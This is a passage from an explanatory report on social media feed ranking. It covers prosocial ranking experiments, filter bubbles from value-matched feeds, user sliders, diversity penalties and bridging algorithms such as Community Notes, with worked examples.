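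*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) registered its ten outcomes before the main results were available, which limits the scope for choosing whichever looked best. But with ten outcomes, there would be a considerable chance that at least one appeared significant even if there were no real effects. The pooled result for polarization has a p-value of about 0.02 and would not be significant after a strict correction for ten tests. The evidence for the 1.5-point change in warmth is weaker, with a p-value of about 0.06 even before correction. The statistical evidence for the decline in reported experience is stronger than for either of these results.

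All five rankers moved polarization in the same direction, which is encouraging. But all five were compared with the same control group, so an unusual control group would have shifted all the results together. The best support for the Challenge's finding comes from two other experiments, Piccardi's and an earlier one by Ro'ee Levy. Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the opposing political side, and the gap between their warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by about one point.

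Stray and colleagues cite a review of other attempts to reduce polarization that found an average effect of 5.4 points. Most of these attempts were single encounters. According to the review, their effects probably would not last, and they probably could not be repeated with millions of people. A platform, however, could leave a new ranking on indefinitely. The Challenge's participants had used the altered feeds for three to four months by the final survey, so the result is probably more than a brief reaction to something new.

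If a platform changed the ranking for everyone, the effect could be larger. Stray and colleagues expect less polarized users to share fewer polarizing posts, and expect politicians and journalists to write more constructively if doing so wins them a larger audience. These predictions are reasonable, but an experiment that changes a few thousand scattered feeds can't test them. Instead of writing more constructively, politicians and journalists might learn to express contempt in language that the classifiers score well.

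### Less hostility or less disagreement

A feed can become less hostile without containing less disagreement. The post "A carbon tax would ruin rural families, and the Senate should reject it" disagrees with the tax's supporters, while "Anyone who backs the carbon tax hates rural people and belongs in jail" attacks them. Piccardi's rule should not lower the first post's rank, because it expresses none of the eight attitudes, but should lower the second's if GPT-3.5 detects at least four of them.

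When researchers working with Meta reduced the number of posts people saw from like-minded sources on Facebook, polarization did not change. Changing whose posts people see seems to affect polarization less than changing how those posts treat opponents, though the experiments differ too much to compare directly.

Piccardi's experiment did not fully separate the effect of hostility from the effect of political content. Pushing down nearly all the hostile posts would have reduced the political share of the feed from about 32% to about 25%, and the posts added in the second experiment were also political. People might have warmed to the other party partly because they were reading less about politics. A third group, with an equal number of calm political posts pushed down, would have tested this. The Add News ranker added news about public affairs, and its result suggests that a feed can reduce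 polarization without becoming less political.

Value-matched ranking could reduce disagreement in a feed while leaving hostility in place, the opposite of what Piccardi's ranker did. Someone who gives more weight to protection of nature will see fewer posts from people with other priorities, but may see more that call those people monsters, because the labels cover the values in a post but not its hostility toward opponents. In the second X experiment, hostile posts from the feeds of people's own side made them feel colder toward the other side. No study has measured whether value-matched feeds have this effect. A ranker could guard against it by scoring hostility separately and subtracting it from a post's overall score, and users could choose how much to subtract.

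### Legitimate anger

People who have suffered an injustice often have good reason to be angry, and a ranking that favours calm could make them harder to hear. Stray and colleagues write that they aim to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it. Whether a ranker serves that aim depends on its weights.

Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic gives each of its six positive qualities a weight of 1/6. It gives moral outrage −1/18 and insults and toxicity −1/8 each. With invented predictions for four posts about a polluted water supply, the scores would be:

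| Post | Predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "My daughter drank that water for three years while the council hid the tests. Shame on them." | Personal story 0.9, reasoning 0.6, moral outrage 0.9 | 0.15 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.20 |
| "The council meets on Tuesday." | None | 0 |
| "Shame on the council." | Moral outrage 0.9 | −0.05 |
| "The council are vermin." | Moral outrage 0.9, insult 0.8, toxicity 0.8 | −0.05 − 0.10 − 0.10 = −0.25 |

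As with MySky, an angry post can rank high if it gives reasons, and the parent's post ranks first, above the neutral announcement. But an equally angry post of only three or four words ranks lower.

The scores also depend on classifiers that make mistakes. The team dropped its profanity classifier because it too often flagged constructive posts, and its nuance classifier because it mostly measured length. In the talk *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Budak (2026), one of the researchers, lists the reliance on toxicity scores among the project's difficulties.

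Piccardi's rule is more open to the objection than the label "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity" suggests. Four of the eight attitudes tend to occur together: dislike of the other party's supporters, avoidance of them, general distrust and scepticism about their facts. A post can therefore reach the threshold without supporting violence or any breach of democratic rules. Suppose a new law could annul a woman's marriage, and she writes that its supporters are bigots, that she wants no contact with them, that she no longer trusts anybody, and that their statistics are lies. The ranker would push her post down along with calls to jail opponents.

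The rule may also affect Republicans and Democrats unequally. It classed 34% of political posts in Republicans' feeds as hostile, compared with 29% in Democrats'. This could reflect a real difference in what X showed them or a bias in GPT-3.5's judgements. Either way, a platform that applied the rule to everyone could expect complaints.

Jia, a co-author of the X experiment, told Northeastern Global News in *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* that the team avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship. But 91% of the hostile posts still disappear from view, so this is a weak defence. Who makes the decision matters more. When a reader turns down hostility in their own feed, the writer can still reach everyone else, but a platform that does so by default can deprive a protest movement of most of its audience. Neither experiment measured whether people became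 less willing to protest or campaign. The Challenge measured interest in the election and found no significant change, but this was based on only about 1,600 answers.

Letting users choose answers much of the objection, but it would probably reduce the benefit. People who enjoy attacks on the other party have little reason to choose to see fewer of them, and those who do may already be the least hostile.

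## Whether matching feeds to users' values narrows what they see

A user who asks for more posts expressing a certain value can end up seeing fewer from the other party, even without thinking about politics, because people's values are related to how they vote. Kolluri and colleagues cite research that links conservatives with conservation values, such as tradition and security, and liberals with universalism, which includes tolerance and concern for nature and everyone's welfare. If people's posts follow the same pattern, a ranking that favours one of these values will also favour posts from one political side.

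### How a value can bring a party with it

As an invented example, suppose X supplies 100 posts by conservatives and 100 by liberals, and 30 of the conservative posts and 10 of the liberal ones strongly express tradition. A conservative user sets tradition to 1 and leaves every other value at 0. The ranker fills the first 20 places from those 40 posts. If nothing else favours either side, those 20 will include on average 15 conservative posts and 5 liberal ones, even though the pool was evenly split.

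If caring, by contrast, is strong in 20 posts from each side, the top 20 will be half conservative and half liberal, so counting posts by party would show no change. But caring would be strong in every one of those top posts, compared with only a fifth of the pool. Posts about ambition, adventure or public order would drop out of the top 20 unless they also expressed caring.

| Values raised | Pool (conservative, liberal) | Posts that strongly express them | Average top 20 |
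|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 100, 100 | 30, 10 | 15, 5 |
| Caring | 100, 100 | 20, 20 | 10, 10 |
| Tradition, one-sided pool | 140, 60 | 42, 6 | 17.5, 2.5 |
| Tradition and caring | 100, 100 | 50, 30 | 12.5, 7.5 |

In the third row, tradition is as common within each party's posts as before, but the pool already leans conservative. In both pools, raising tradition triples the odds that a post is conservative, and in this one it leaves the user with two or three liberal posts. In the last row, adding a value that the parties share brings the split back toward even, assuming that no post expresses both values.

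The effect also depends on the user's politics. A liberal who values tradition and uses the same setting would see 15 conservative posts instead of 10, so value matching would work against a political echo chamber.

People's choices in the Alexandria experiment suggest that most settings would have a milder effect than raising tradition alone. Users with the full library adjusted about 38 values each, and the ones they raised most often (knowledge, usefulness and wisdom) aren't obviously partisan. But one participant, who had only a short list, missed "progressive values, human rights values, art and literature values", and a slider for progressive values would filter quite openly by party.

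In the experiments with nineteen sliders, people recognised their own feed best when they had changed only one slider, but changing only one is also likely to narrow a feed most. Blending many values should keep more variety, but users may then struggle to notice the sliders' effect.

### What the researchers expect

Kolluri and colleagues, who build these rankers, warn of a "values-based filter bubble" in which users raise only the values that fit their ideology. They also point out that engagement ranking can already create bubbles without giving people controls for leaving them. They think more control could make society either more cohesive or more polarized in the long run.

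Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that a feed in which everything matches the user's values would be "a very scary and dark reality". He said he had no data, but speculated that many people want to see diverse content and engage with people across divides. In Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), his co-author Michael Bernstein says feeds shouldn't "obsequiously feed us only content we agree with" and should help mend disagreements.

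If Epstein is right about what people want, the nineteen sliders give them no good way to ask for it. He acknowledged that Schwartz's circle may not include a wish for diversity. The closest value is tolerance, but raising that slider promotes posts that express tolerance, which could all come from people who agree with the user. An opponent's post about farm subsidies would score 0 for tolerance. Alexandria also lacks a good way to ask for diversity.

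A 2010 experiment by Munson and Resnick supports Epstein's guess for at least some people. Participants were dissatisfied when most of the political articles they saw disagreed with them, but when most agreed, some were satisfied and others weren't. This suggests that some readers avoid challenge while others look for variety, though it doesn't show how many would choose variety in a feed they use every day.

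The research team also makes a more hopeful argument in an essay that Fast Company published as *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* and Stuff reprinted. The team argues that matching feeds to values "may open a possible door out of echo chambers", whereas engagement ranking shows people opposing views and leaves them to make sense of those views themselves. The researchers would show people posts from across party lines that also reflect something they value. For example, a liberal who cares about nature might see a conservative farmer's post about keeping a river clean for the grandchildren.

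This is plausible for values that both sides express, like caring in the example above. But the ranker the team tested would place the farmer's post no higher than an equally green post by a liberal activist. For tradition, it produces the 15–5 split. The essay in effect argues for combining value matching with bridging, which nobody has tested.

### When people choose post by post

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, by Smitha Milli and colleagues, provides the closest evidence on the political mix. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Many people took part more than once, so the study covers 1,730 pairs of timelines.

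Participants rated every tweet without being told which timeline it came from. They judged the emotions it expressed and said how it made them feel. If it was political, they also said which way it leaned and whether it was hostile to the other side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers used the answers to this last question to build a third timeline, which nobody used in practice. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then took the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. They also tried a version that subtracted half a point from hostile tweets.

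The table shows how each timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostility penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Anger readers felt | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Happiness readers felt | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
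| Hostility toward the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Readers' feelings about their opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the −0.04 for readers' own anger. Ranking by stated preference removed most of the anger and hostility that engagement ranking had added. The tweets it showed were still slightly angrier than those in a chronological feed, perhaps because about half the tweets in the pool came from the engagement-ranked timeline.

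Less encouragingly, the stated-preference timeline had the largest share of tweets from the reader's own side and the smallest share from the other side. In the chronological timeline, 48% of political tweets came from the reader's own side and 11% from the other. Engagement ranking raised these shares to 50% and 16%.

Ranking by stated preferences also made tweets attacking the reader's own side rarer, but it barely changed the share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents, which was 33%, compared with 34% under engagement ranking. A feed can therefore become less hostile overall while still containing many attacks on the other side.

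People may not have lost anything valuable when the opposing tweets disappeared. The engagement timeline contained more tweets from opponents, but its tweets made readers feel worse about those opponents than chronological ones did. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the engagement and stated-preference timelines in how readers felt about either side. A value-matched feed would presumably remove some of the same infuriating material that makes X's feed clash with Democrats' values. Measuring exposure to the other side only by counting posts would give an insult the same weight as a good argument.

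Because the scores were whole numbers, the half-point penalty could only separate tweets that a user had rated equally. The version with the penalty satisfied users' stated preferences just as well as the original. It also halved the share of political tweets attacking users' opponents, to 17%, without showing users more from their own side than the other timelines did. At least some of the narrowing in the original version therefore came from choosing at random among tweets that users liked equally.

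The analysis was exploratory, and more than three quarters of participants leaned Democratic. On average, two or three of the ten tweets appeared in both timelines, so the researchers were choosing ten tweets from a pool of only about eighteen. They suggest that a larger pool might contain civil posts from political opponents that users would welcome. It might equally let users avoid their opponents altogether.

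Voting on posts also differs from setting value weights. A user who votes no on a tweet may be reacting to the author's party, which value labels don't record, so value matching might narrow the political mix less than voting would with the same pool of posts. But the ranker that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested picks 20 posts from about 270, which is much more selective than picking 10 from 18 and could narrow the mix more. The existing data don't show which difference matters more.

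The effect may also depend on the kind of group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, who defined people's own group by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement increased exposure to people's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own race or religion may be more automatic, while favouring one's own political side is partly deliberate. If so, asking people to reflect on their values before they open a feed would do little to correct a political bias.

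### Sliders for political news

In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026) studied how giving people sliders affected the news they saw. The paper first appeared in 2024, and the experiment ran in late 2021. In it, 102 American voters used a recommender built for the study, with 35,000 articles on eleven political topics, each rated from −2 (extreme liberal) to 2 (extreme conservative).

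Participants first answered questions about their views and interests, which gave the system a starting profile. They then saw one article at a time until they had voted 30 up or down, which took about an hour. Half could only vote. The other half also had two sliders for each topic, one for how much of it they wanted and one for its average political leaning. The system took them to the sliders after every five articles, and whenever they had voted down three in a row. It ranked articles by this formula:

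score = 0.4 × predicted chance of an up-vote + 0.6 × average match with the user's topics and leanings

The researchers compared the 200 top-ranked articles at the start and end of each session. "Extremeness" is the average distance of the articles' ratings from zero. "Diversity" is 1 if the five possible ratings are equally common and 0 if every article has the same rating.

| Change during the session | Votes only | Votes and sliders |
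|---|---|---|
| Extremeness, everyone | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Extremeness, third with the least extreme news at the start | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Extremeness, middle third | −0.12 | −0.43 |
| Extremeness, third with the most extreme news at the start | −0.01 | −0.40 |
| Diversity, everyone | −0.16 | −0.17 |

People with sliders seem to have moved toward moderately partisan news, whether they started with very partisan or mild news. But each third contained only about 17 people per condition, and none of the differences between the two conditions would remain statistically significant after the researchers' own correction for multiple tests. The loss of diversity is more certain, and it was almost the same with and without sliders. Going from three equally common ratings to two would lower the diversity score by 0.25.

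News can become less extreme and less diverse at the same time. A list with equal numbers of articles at each of the five ratings has an extremeness of 1.2 and a diversity of 1. A list made up entirely of mildly liberal articles has an extremeness of 1 and a diversity of 0. The second list scores better on extremeness even though it contains no conservative articles.

The design of the sliders may have contributed. Someone who sets the slider for taxes to the centre could get a mixture of left and right or only centrist articles, because the slider controls the average and not the spread. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their interface allows variety across topics but may reduce it within a topic. They suggest letting people ask for only liberal views on one subject and both sides on another, though this would make the interface more complicated. Value sliders have a similar limit, since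 users can ask for more or less of a value but not for a range.

People with sliders said they enjoyed the system less, though they felt they had learned more about how news recommenders work. Those without sliders agreed at first that they had seen diverse articles, but their agreement fell substantially when the researchers showed them a chart of the articles' political ratings. So people can be in a narrow feed without noticing, which makes them unlikely to correct it.

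### How a feed could narrow its own supply

The studies so far cover single sessions or single timelines. Over weeks, likes and replies on value-matched posts could also lead X to supply more posts like them, and the ranker would then choose from an increasingly one-sided pool.

To see how fast this could go, take the conservative user who raised tradition. Suppose that after each round the pool moves a fifth of the way toward the mix in the feed:

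| Round | Conservative share of the pool | Conservative share of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 55% | 79% |
| 5 | 68% | 87% |
| 10 | 83% | 94% |

The user never touches the slider again, and their tastes don't change. Even so, the feed and the pool keep moving in the same direction as long as the feed leans further than the pool and the pool follows the feed. The invented fraction of a fifth determines only how fast they move.

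Replies could slow or stop the loop if, as Epstein and colleagues argue, people reply more to posts that clash with their values. In the first round the user sees 15 conservative posts and 5 liberal ones. If each liberal post draws three times as much weighted engagement as each conservative one, X receives equally strong signals for both kinds of post (15 × 1 = 5 × 3), and the pool stays balanced. The tendency to reply to clashing posts, which fills X's own feed with them, could thus keep some variety in a value-matched feed, though much of that variety might be posts that provoke angry replies.

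Changes in whom people follow would last longer. X's own algorithm seems to have led people to follow more conservative activists, and people don't usually unfollow accounts when they change a setting. A few weeks of value-matched ranking could leave a user following more like-minded accounts even after they uninstall the extension.

Liu and colleagues summarise a 2021 study in which several of the same researchers simulated people reading political news chosen by a recommender, and found a similar feedback loop. Readers who started with extreme news got still more extreme news. The recommender was least accurate for people whose views differed by topic, and often showed them articles with the same political leaning on every topic. For example, someone who is liberal on guns and conservative on taxes might get liberal articles about both.

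The later experiment with real people supports part of this account. The group without sliders lost diversity within 30 votes, so a system can narrow quickly just by learning from reactions. However, the experiment didn't reproduce the rise in extremeness. Its recommender updated after every vote, while X weighs a short session against a long history, so narrowing would probably take longer there.

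A Bluesky feed that ranked all public posts by value and ignored the user's likes would avoid the loop, because the user's reactions couldn't change which posts were ranked. The feed could still be narrow, but it would get narrower only if the user changed the weights or people began to post differently. People might do that if value-matched feeds became popular. For example, a politician who wanted to reach users with a high setting for tradition could mention tradition more often.

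### Whether a narrower feed changes attitudes

The best-known experiments give little support, at least over short periods, to the idea that echo chambers make opinions more extreme or opponents more hateful. Many people worry about echo chambers because they expect these effects.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) reported the Facebook experiment in which seeing fewer posts from like-minded sources did not change people's polarization. This is good evidence that somewhat widening an established user's feed has little effect on polarization in the short term. It is weaker evidence about narrowing, because the experiment reduced like-minded posts rather than increasing them. People who had used Facebook for years may also have formed their opinions long before the experiment began.

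*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) tested narrowing more directly. The researchers built a video site resembling YouTube and gave some people recommendations that leaned to one side and others a more balanced selection. The slanted recommendations had limited effects on polarization. This fits research that Milli and colleagues review, which found that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, meaning many viewers were already looking for those channels.

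Neither experiment tested a feed that people chose for themselves and used for a year. People who build a narrow feed on purpose may differ from people assigned one by researchers, and they may trust its contents more because they picked the values. Both experiments also varied the political leaning of what people saw. A feed can be balanced between the parties but narrow in its values, such as one made up almost entirely of posts about caring, and the effects of such a feed on attitudes remain untested.

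Narrower feeds could also cause harms other than polarization. Someone who rarely sees opposing arguments may understand them poorly or overestimate how many people share their view, without becoming more hostile. The participants who thought their one-sided articles were diverse made a similar mistake about their own reading.

When a feed narrows, the posts that remain may matter more than the ones that disappear. Losing most of the other side's posts might do no political harm if recipes and football replace them, but if attacks on opponents replace them, users could grow colder toward those opponents, as they did in the field experiment on X when hostile posts were added to their feeds.

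## Ways to limit narrowing while keeping user control

In the earlier example, a user who raised the weight on tradition got 15 conservative posts and 5 liberal ones from an evenly split pool. Anyone widening that feed has to decide how far to overrule the user. Limiting how much weight users can give a value overrules them the most, while a clearer settings page hardly overrules them at all.

### Capping a value's share of the feed

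Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose letting users change how common a value is in their feed, but only within some percentile range of the whole population. This would make it hard to remove a competing value completely. They did not test the idea or suggest particular percentiles.

Suppose posts expressing tradition make up 5% of a feed at the 10th percentile and 30% of one at the 90th, and a platform adopts these shares as its limits. A feed of 20 posts would then contain between one and six that express tradition. In the example, the ranker would fill six places with these posts and the other 14 from the rest of the pool. If nothing else favours either side, the user would see a nearly even split, with an average of 10.6 conservative posts and 9.4 liberal ones.

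The obvious way to enforce a cap is to shrink the user's weights, but this often fails. If tradition is the only value with a weight, lowering it from 1 to 0.4 multiplies every score by 0.4 and leaves the order unchanged. Shrinking works better when the user has set several values. Here the user asks for tradition at 1, caring at 0.5 and stimulation at −1, and the platform reduces tradition to 0.4 and stimulation to −0.2:

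| Invented post | Label | Score with the user's weights | Score with capped weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feast-day procession | Tradition 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooking for a sick neighbour | Caring 6 | 3 | 3 |
| A first parachute jump | Stimulation 5 | −5 | −1 |

The cap moves the post about the neighbour to the top. But the post about the parachute jump still ranks below every post that scores 0, and the pool has so many of those that the user may never reach it. To guarantee such posts a minimum share of the feed, the platform would have to reserve places for them.

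Somebody also has to set the range. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest using social choice (formal rules for combining many people's preferences) or other democratic methods. Limits based on percentiles of what users see today would preserve the bias of X's ranking, which amplified tradition and demoted caring. They could also be unfair to a small religious community whose members want more posts about tradition than 90% of users see.

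A platform could ask a panel of randomly chosen citizens to set the limits. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes such panels deliberating on abortion law in Ireland and climate policy in France. But even a fair procedure would leave some users with posts they don't want. Someone who has just lost a parent might turn down the weight on caring to avoid posts about sick relatives, and a minimum share for caring would bring some of them back. An upper limit is less intrusive because it only stops one value from filling the feed.

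### Subtracting a penalty for repetition

A gentler approach makes each post compete with the posts already chosen. The computer scientists Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced one such method, maximal marginal relevance, for search results in 1998. It builds a list one item at a time, always taking the item with the highest value of:

λ × match − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar item already chosen

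Match is how well the post fits the user's weights, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ (lambda) sets the balance between match and variety. At λ = 1 the method simply ranks by match. Suppose a photo of a feast-day procession already has first place, and three invented posts compete for second:

| Candidate | Match | Similarity to the first post | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
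| Another procession | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.03 | −0.53 |
| A grandmother's bread recipe | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.15 | −0.18 |
| A complaint about parking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.8 the second procession post ranks second, at 0.5 the recipe does, and at 0.2 the parking complaint does, because it resembles none of the other posts. A moderate penalty for similarity therefore brings up a different kind of traditional post, but a heavy one brings up a post that doesn't fit what the user asked for.

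Picking 20 posts from 270 takes about 5,000 comparisons between posts, which a computer can do almost instantly once it has turned each post into a list of numbers. Deciding what counts as similar is harder. The feed can still be narrow in its values if the software compares only subjects. If it compares value labels, the procession and the recipe look nearly identical, and the penalty works directly against what the user asked for. To widen the political mix, the software would have to estimate each author's politics, which many authors would resent.

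MySky's default feed already penalises repeated authors and topics, which is meant to increase variety in both but not necessarily in values or parties. Users can change the penalties, so this remedy only slightly limits their freedom.

More variety in a feed may not improve how people feel about their opponents. Ovadya and Thorburn question whether "exposure diversity", the idea that seeing unfamiliar sources brings people together, is a good measure of success, because research suggests that indiscriminately showing people the other side's posts can make relations worse.

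### Inviting people to follow the other side

The effect of showing people opposing posts seems to depend a lot on which posts they see and whether they agreed to see them. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, published in the American Economic Review in 2021, Levy (2020) tested optional invitations to follow news outlets on Facebook. In early 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users completed a survey. Near the end, a randomly chosen third could click a button to follow up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and The New York Times. Another third could follow up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News and The Wall Street Journal, and the rest received no offer. Participants were not paid to follow outlets and could unfollow them later.

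In a talk about the experiment, Levy (2024) reported that 48% of survey participants offered outlets from the opposing side followed at least one, compared with 59% of those offered outlets from their own side. In a smaller group tracked with a browser extension, the offer of opposing outlets raised visits to those outlets' websites from 1.7 to about 3 per person over two weeks. The effect on people's news diet faded over the following weeks but was still detectable after twelve.

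About two months after the offer, 17,635 people answered a second survey. On an index of hostility toward the other party, those offered opposing outlets scored 0.03 standard deviations lower than those offered matching ones. For people who followed an outlet, Levy estimates a difference of 0.06. The offers did not detectably change political opinions. These effects are small, and more than half the participants had dropped out, though at similar rates in the two groups that received offers. The effect is in the same range as the Add News ranker's, which Stray and colleagues tested by inserting balanced news without asking users. However, the two studies used different indices and comparison groups.

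An earlier experiment on Twitter had the opposite result. Levy recounts that Bail and colleagues paid people to follow automated accounts that shared opposing views, and participants' opinions moved further from those views. Levy suggests that opinion leaders may annoy people more than news outlets do, and that people who could refuse or ignore the material would avoid what upset them most. "I didn't force anyone to read anything," Levy said in AEA's *The Facebook filter bubble* (2021). If Levy's explanation is right, that freedom to refuse may be part of why the invitation worked.

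Facebook's ranking reduced the invitation's effect. People saw far fewer posts from opposing outlets than from matching ones, partly because they followed fewer of them and seem to have used Facebook less. But the largest factor was that Facebook showed people fewer posts from the opposing outlets they did follow. A value ranker could easily do the same. If a conservative with tradition set to 1 followed MSNBC, most of its posts would probably score 0 and move down the feed. To prevent this, the ranker would have to reserve a few places for accounts the user had followed for variety.

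Choosing outlets is also a rough way to choose views. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), including Levy, measured the political slant of about a million articles from roughly 100 American outlets in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*. They found that 70% of the variation in slant was within outlets rather than between them. A liberal could therefore follow a conservative newspaper and mainly read its least conservative articles. In Levy's experiment, there was no sign that Facebook selected articles this way, but readers can do it themselves.

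### Rewarding approval from both sides

Bridging scores posts partly by approval from opposing sides. Ovadya and Thorburn define its goal as increasing "mutual understanding and trust across divides", and they consider approval by people who normally disagree the most promising signal. Majority approval is different because it can come from one large group alone.

Community Notes, the system X uses to add context to misleading posts, applies this idea. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's, and X shows a note publicly only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula for predicting a rating:

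predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's general approval + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software infers viewpoints from the ratings, without being given anyone's politics. It places every rater and note on a single line, at the positions that best explain who rated which notes as helpful. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their positions is positive and explains part of the approval. The rest is the note's general approval, which must be at least 0.40 for the note to count as helpful.

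In this invented example, nine out of ten raters belong to camp A. The overall average is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and the camps' viewpoints are +1 and −1:

| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Camp A finds it helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Camp B finds it helpful | 10% | 70% |
| All raters find it helpful | 82% | 79% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| General approval | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Note 1 would win a vote, but only Note 2 passes the threshold. The real system is stricter than this arithmetic because, when it fits the formula, it penalises large values of general approval five times as heavily as large viewpoint values. It therefore attributes agreement between like-minded people to their shared viewpoint where it can. *Birdwatch* (2022), the original paper on the system, explains that a note can then score highly only if people with a range of viewpoints rate it helpful.

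A feed could estimate general approval for ordinary posts and add it to the value score:

score = value match + b × general approval

With b at 5, a bitter post about young people that scores 6 for tradition but −0.1 for general approval gets 5.5. A post about restoring a village mill that scores 4 for tradition and 0.5 for general approval gets 6.5, so it ranks higher. The user still sees plenty about tradition, but more of it comes from posts that both sides like. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also suggest using bridging to find posts that express opposing values but that people broadly appreciate. The bonus alone wouldn't achieve this, because a post that scores 0 for tradition and 0.6 for general approval gets only 3. The feed would need to reserve places for such posts. Users keep control if they can set b themselves, including to 0.

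A value ranker could replace the left–right political spectrum with users' own value settings, and look for posts that appeal both to people who give more weight to tradition and to people who give more weight to independent thought. This would directly address narrowness in values.

X began collecting suitable data in June 2025. According to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025), a small group of Community Notes contributors would rate ordinary posts that had attracted early likes, to help develop an open-source algorithm for finding posts that people with different perspectives like. X said the ratings would not affect a post's reach, as Social Media Today reported, but might later help "spotlight" such posts. In the nearest test in a feed, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's Diverse Approval ranker did not significantly reduce polarization. But it used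 a language model to predict what each party would like, so approval from real people might work better.

### Where bridging goes wrong

Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that puppy videos win approval from everyone without improving political debate, and that people on the left and right may bond over a shared prejudice against a minority. They also cite a study in which one intervention reduced hostility between parties but increased support for partisan violence. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) adds that bridging systems built on language models may favour generic posts, and that people could game them, for example by sarcastically pretending to be curious. Value matching partly protects against blandness, because a puppy video with no relevant values gets only the approval bonus.

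The charge that bridging suppresses contentious truths is harder to answer. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, cites the criticism that it favours topics people can agree on and may neglect checkable but divisive claims. A feed that ranked climate posts this way might show posts about tree planting and leave out the temperature record. A modest bonus for bridging posts does less damage than a strict threshold, because a divisive post can still rank high by matching the user's values.

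Minorities can also lose out when their disagreement doesn't follow the main divide. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X places viewpoints on a single line to avoid reading too much into limited data, with more dimensions expected as the data grow. Suppose a religious minority makes up 5% of raters and all of them reject a post as insulting, while 80% of the other raters in both camps like it. Overall approval falls only from 80% to 76%. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that used this kind of bridging but also ranked statements by their approval in the group that liked them least. The insulting post would then score 0. But this method gives every group something close to a veto, and somebody has to decide which groups count.

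Bridging is also slow. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty on general approval works as if each note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. A note whose general approval would eventually settle at 0.6 therefore needs about 18 ratings to reach the 0.40 threshold. Among 529,847 notes that failed only this threshold, a third would have passed with more ratings of the same quality. A feed needs scores within minutes of a post appearing, when hardly anyone has reacted, so it would have to predict approval or favour older posts.

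### Showing people what their settings do

Giving users better information doesn't restrict them. Before applying a new setting, a ranker could show a few of the posts it would push out of the top 20. The user who raised the weight on tradition might notice a liberal neighbour's post about the school among them and choose a lower weight. This preview would show users what they are about to lose, whereas MySky's explanations cover only the posts that appear. The software wouldn't have to label anyone's politics to do this.

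People who want variety also need a way to ask for it, but neither the nineteen sliders nor Alexandria offers one. A slider could control λ in the repetition penalty, since that formula compares posts with one another. Its label would have to specify the kind of variety, because people can misjudge how diverse a feed is.

Settings also go out of date. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that people's values can shift after major life events, and recommend letting users revisit their settings at any time. An occasional invitation to do so would reach people who never open the settings page. It should show how the feed has changed as well as where the sliders are, because the feed can narrow while the user's weights stay the same, as it did in the feedback loop described earlier.

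Invitations like these can still fail, because people may look at a narrow feed and decide they like it. In Levy's experiment, nearly half of the people offered opposing outlets accepted when doing so took one click, which gives some reason for optimism. The experiment doesn't show how many would accept a third or fourth reminder.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also suggest a button for marking posts that "align with my values". It would save users from adjusting sliders, but people would probably press it mostly on posts they agreed with, which could narrow the feed further. A second button for "I disagree, but I'm glad I saw this" would counteract that. It would also record approval from people who disagree, which bridging needs and likes rarely capture.
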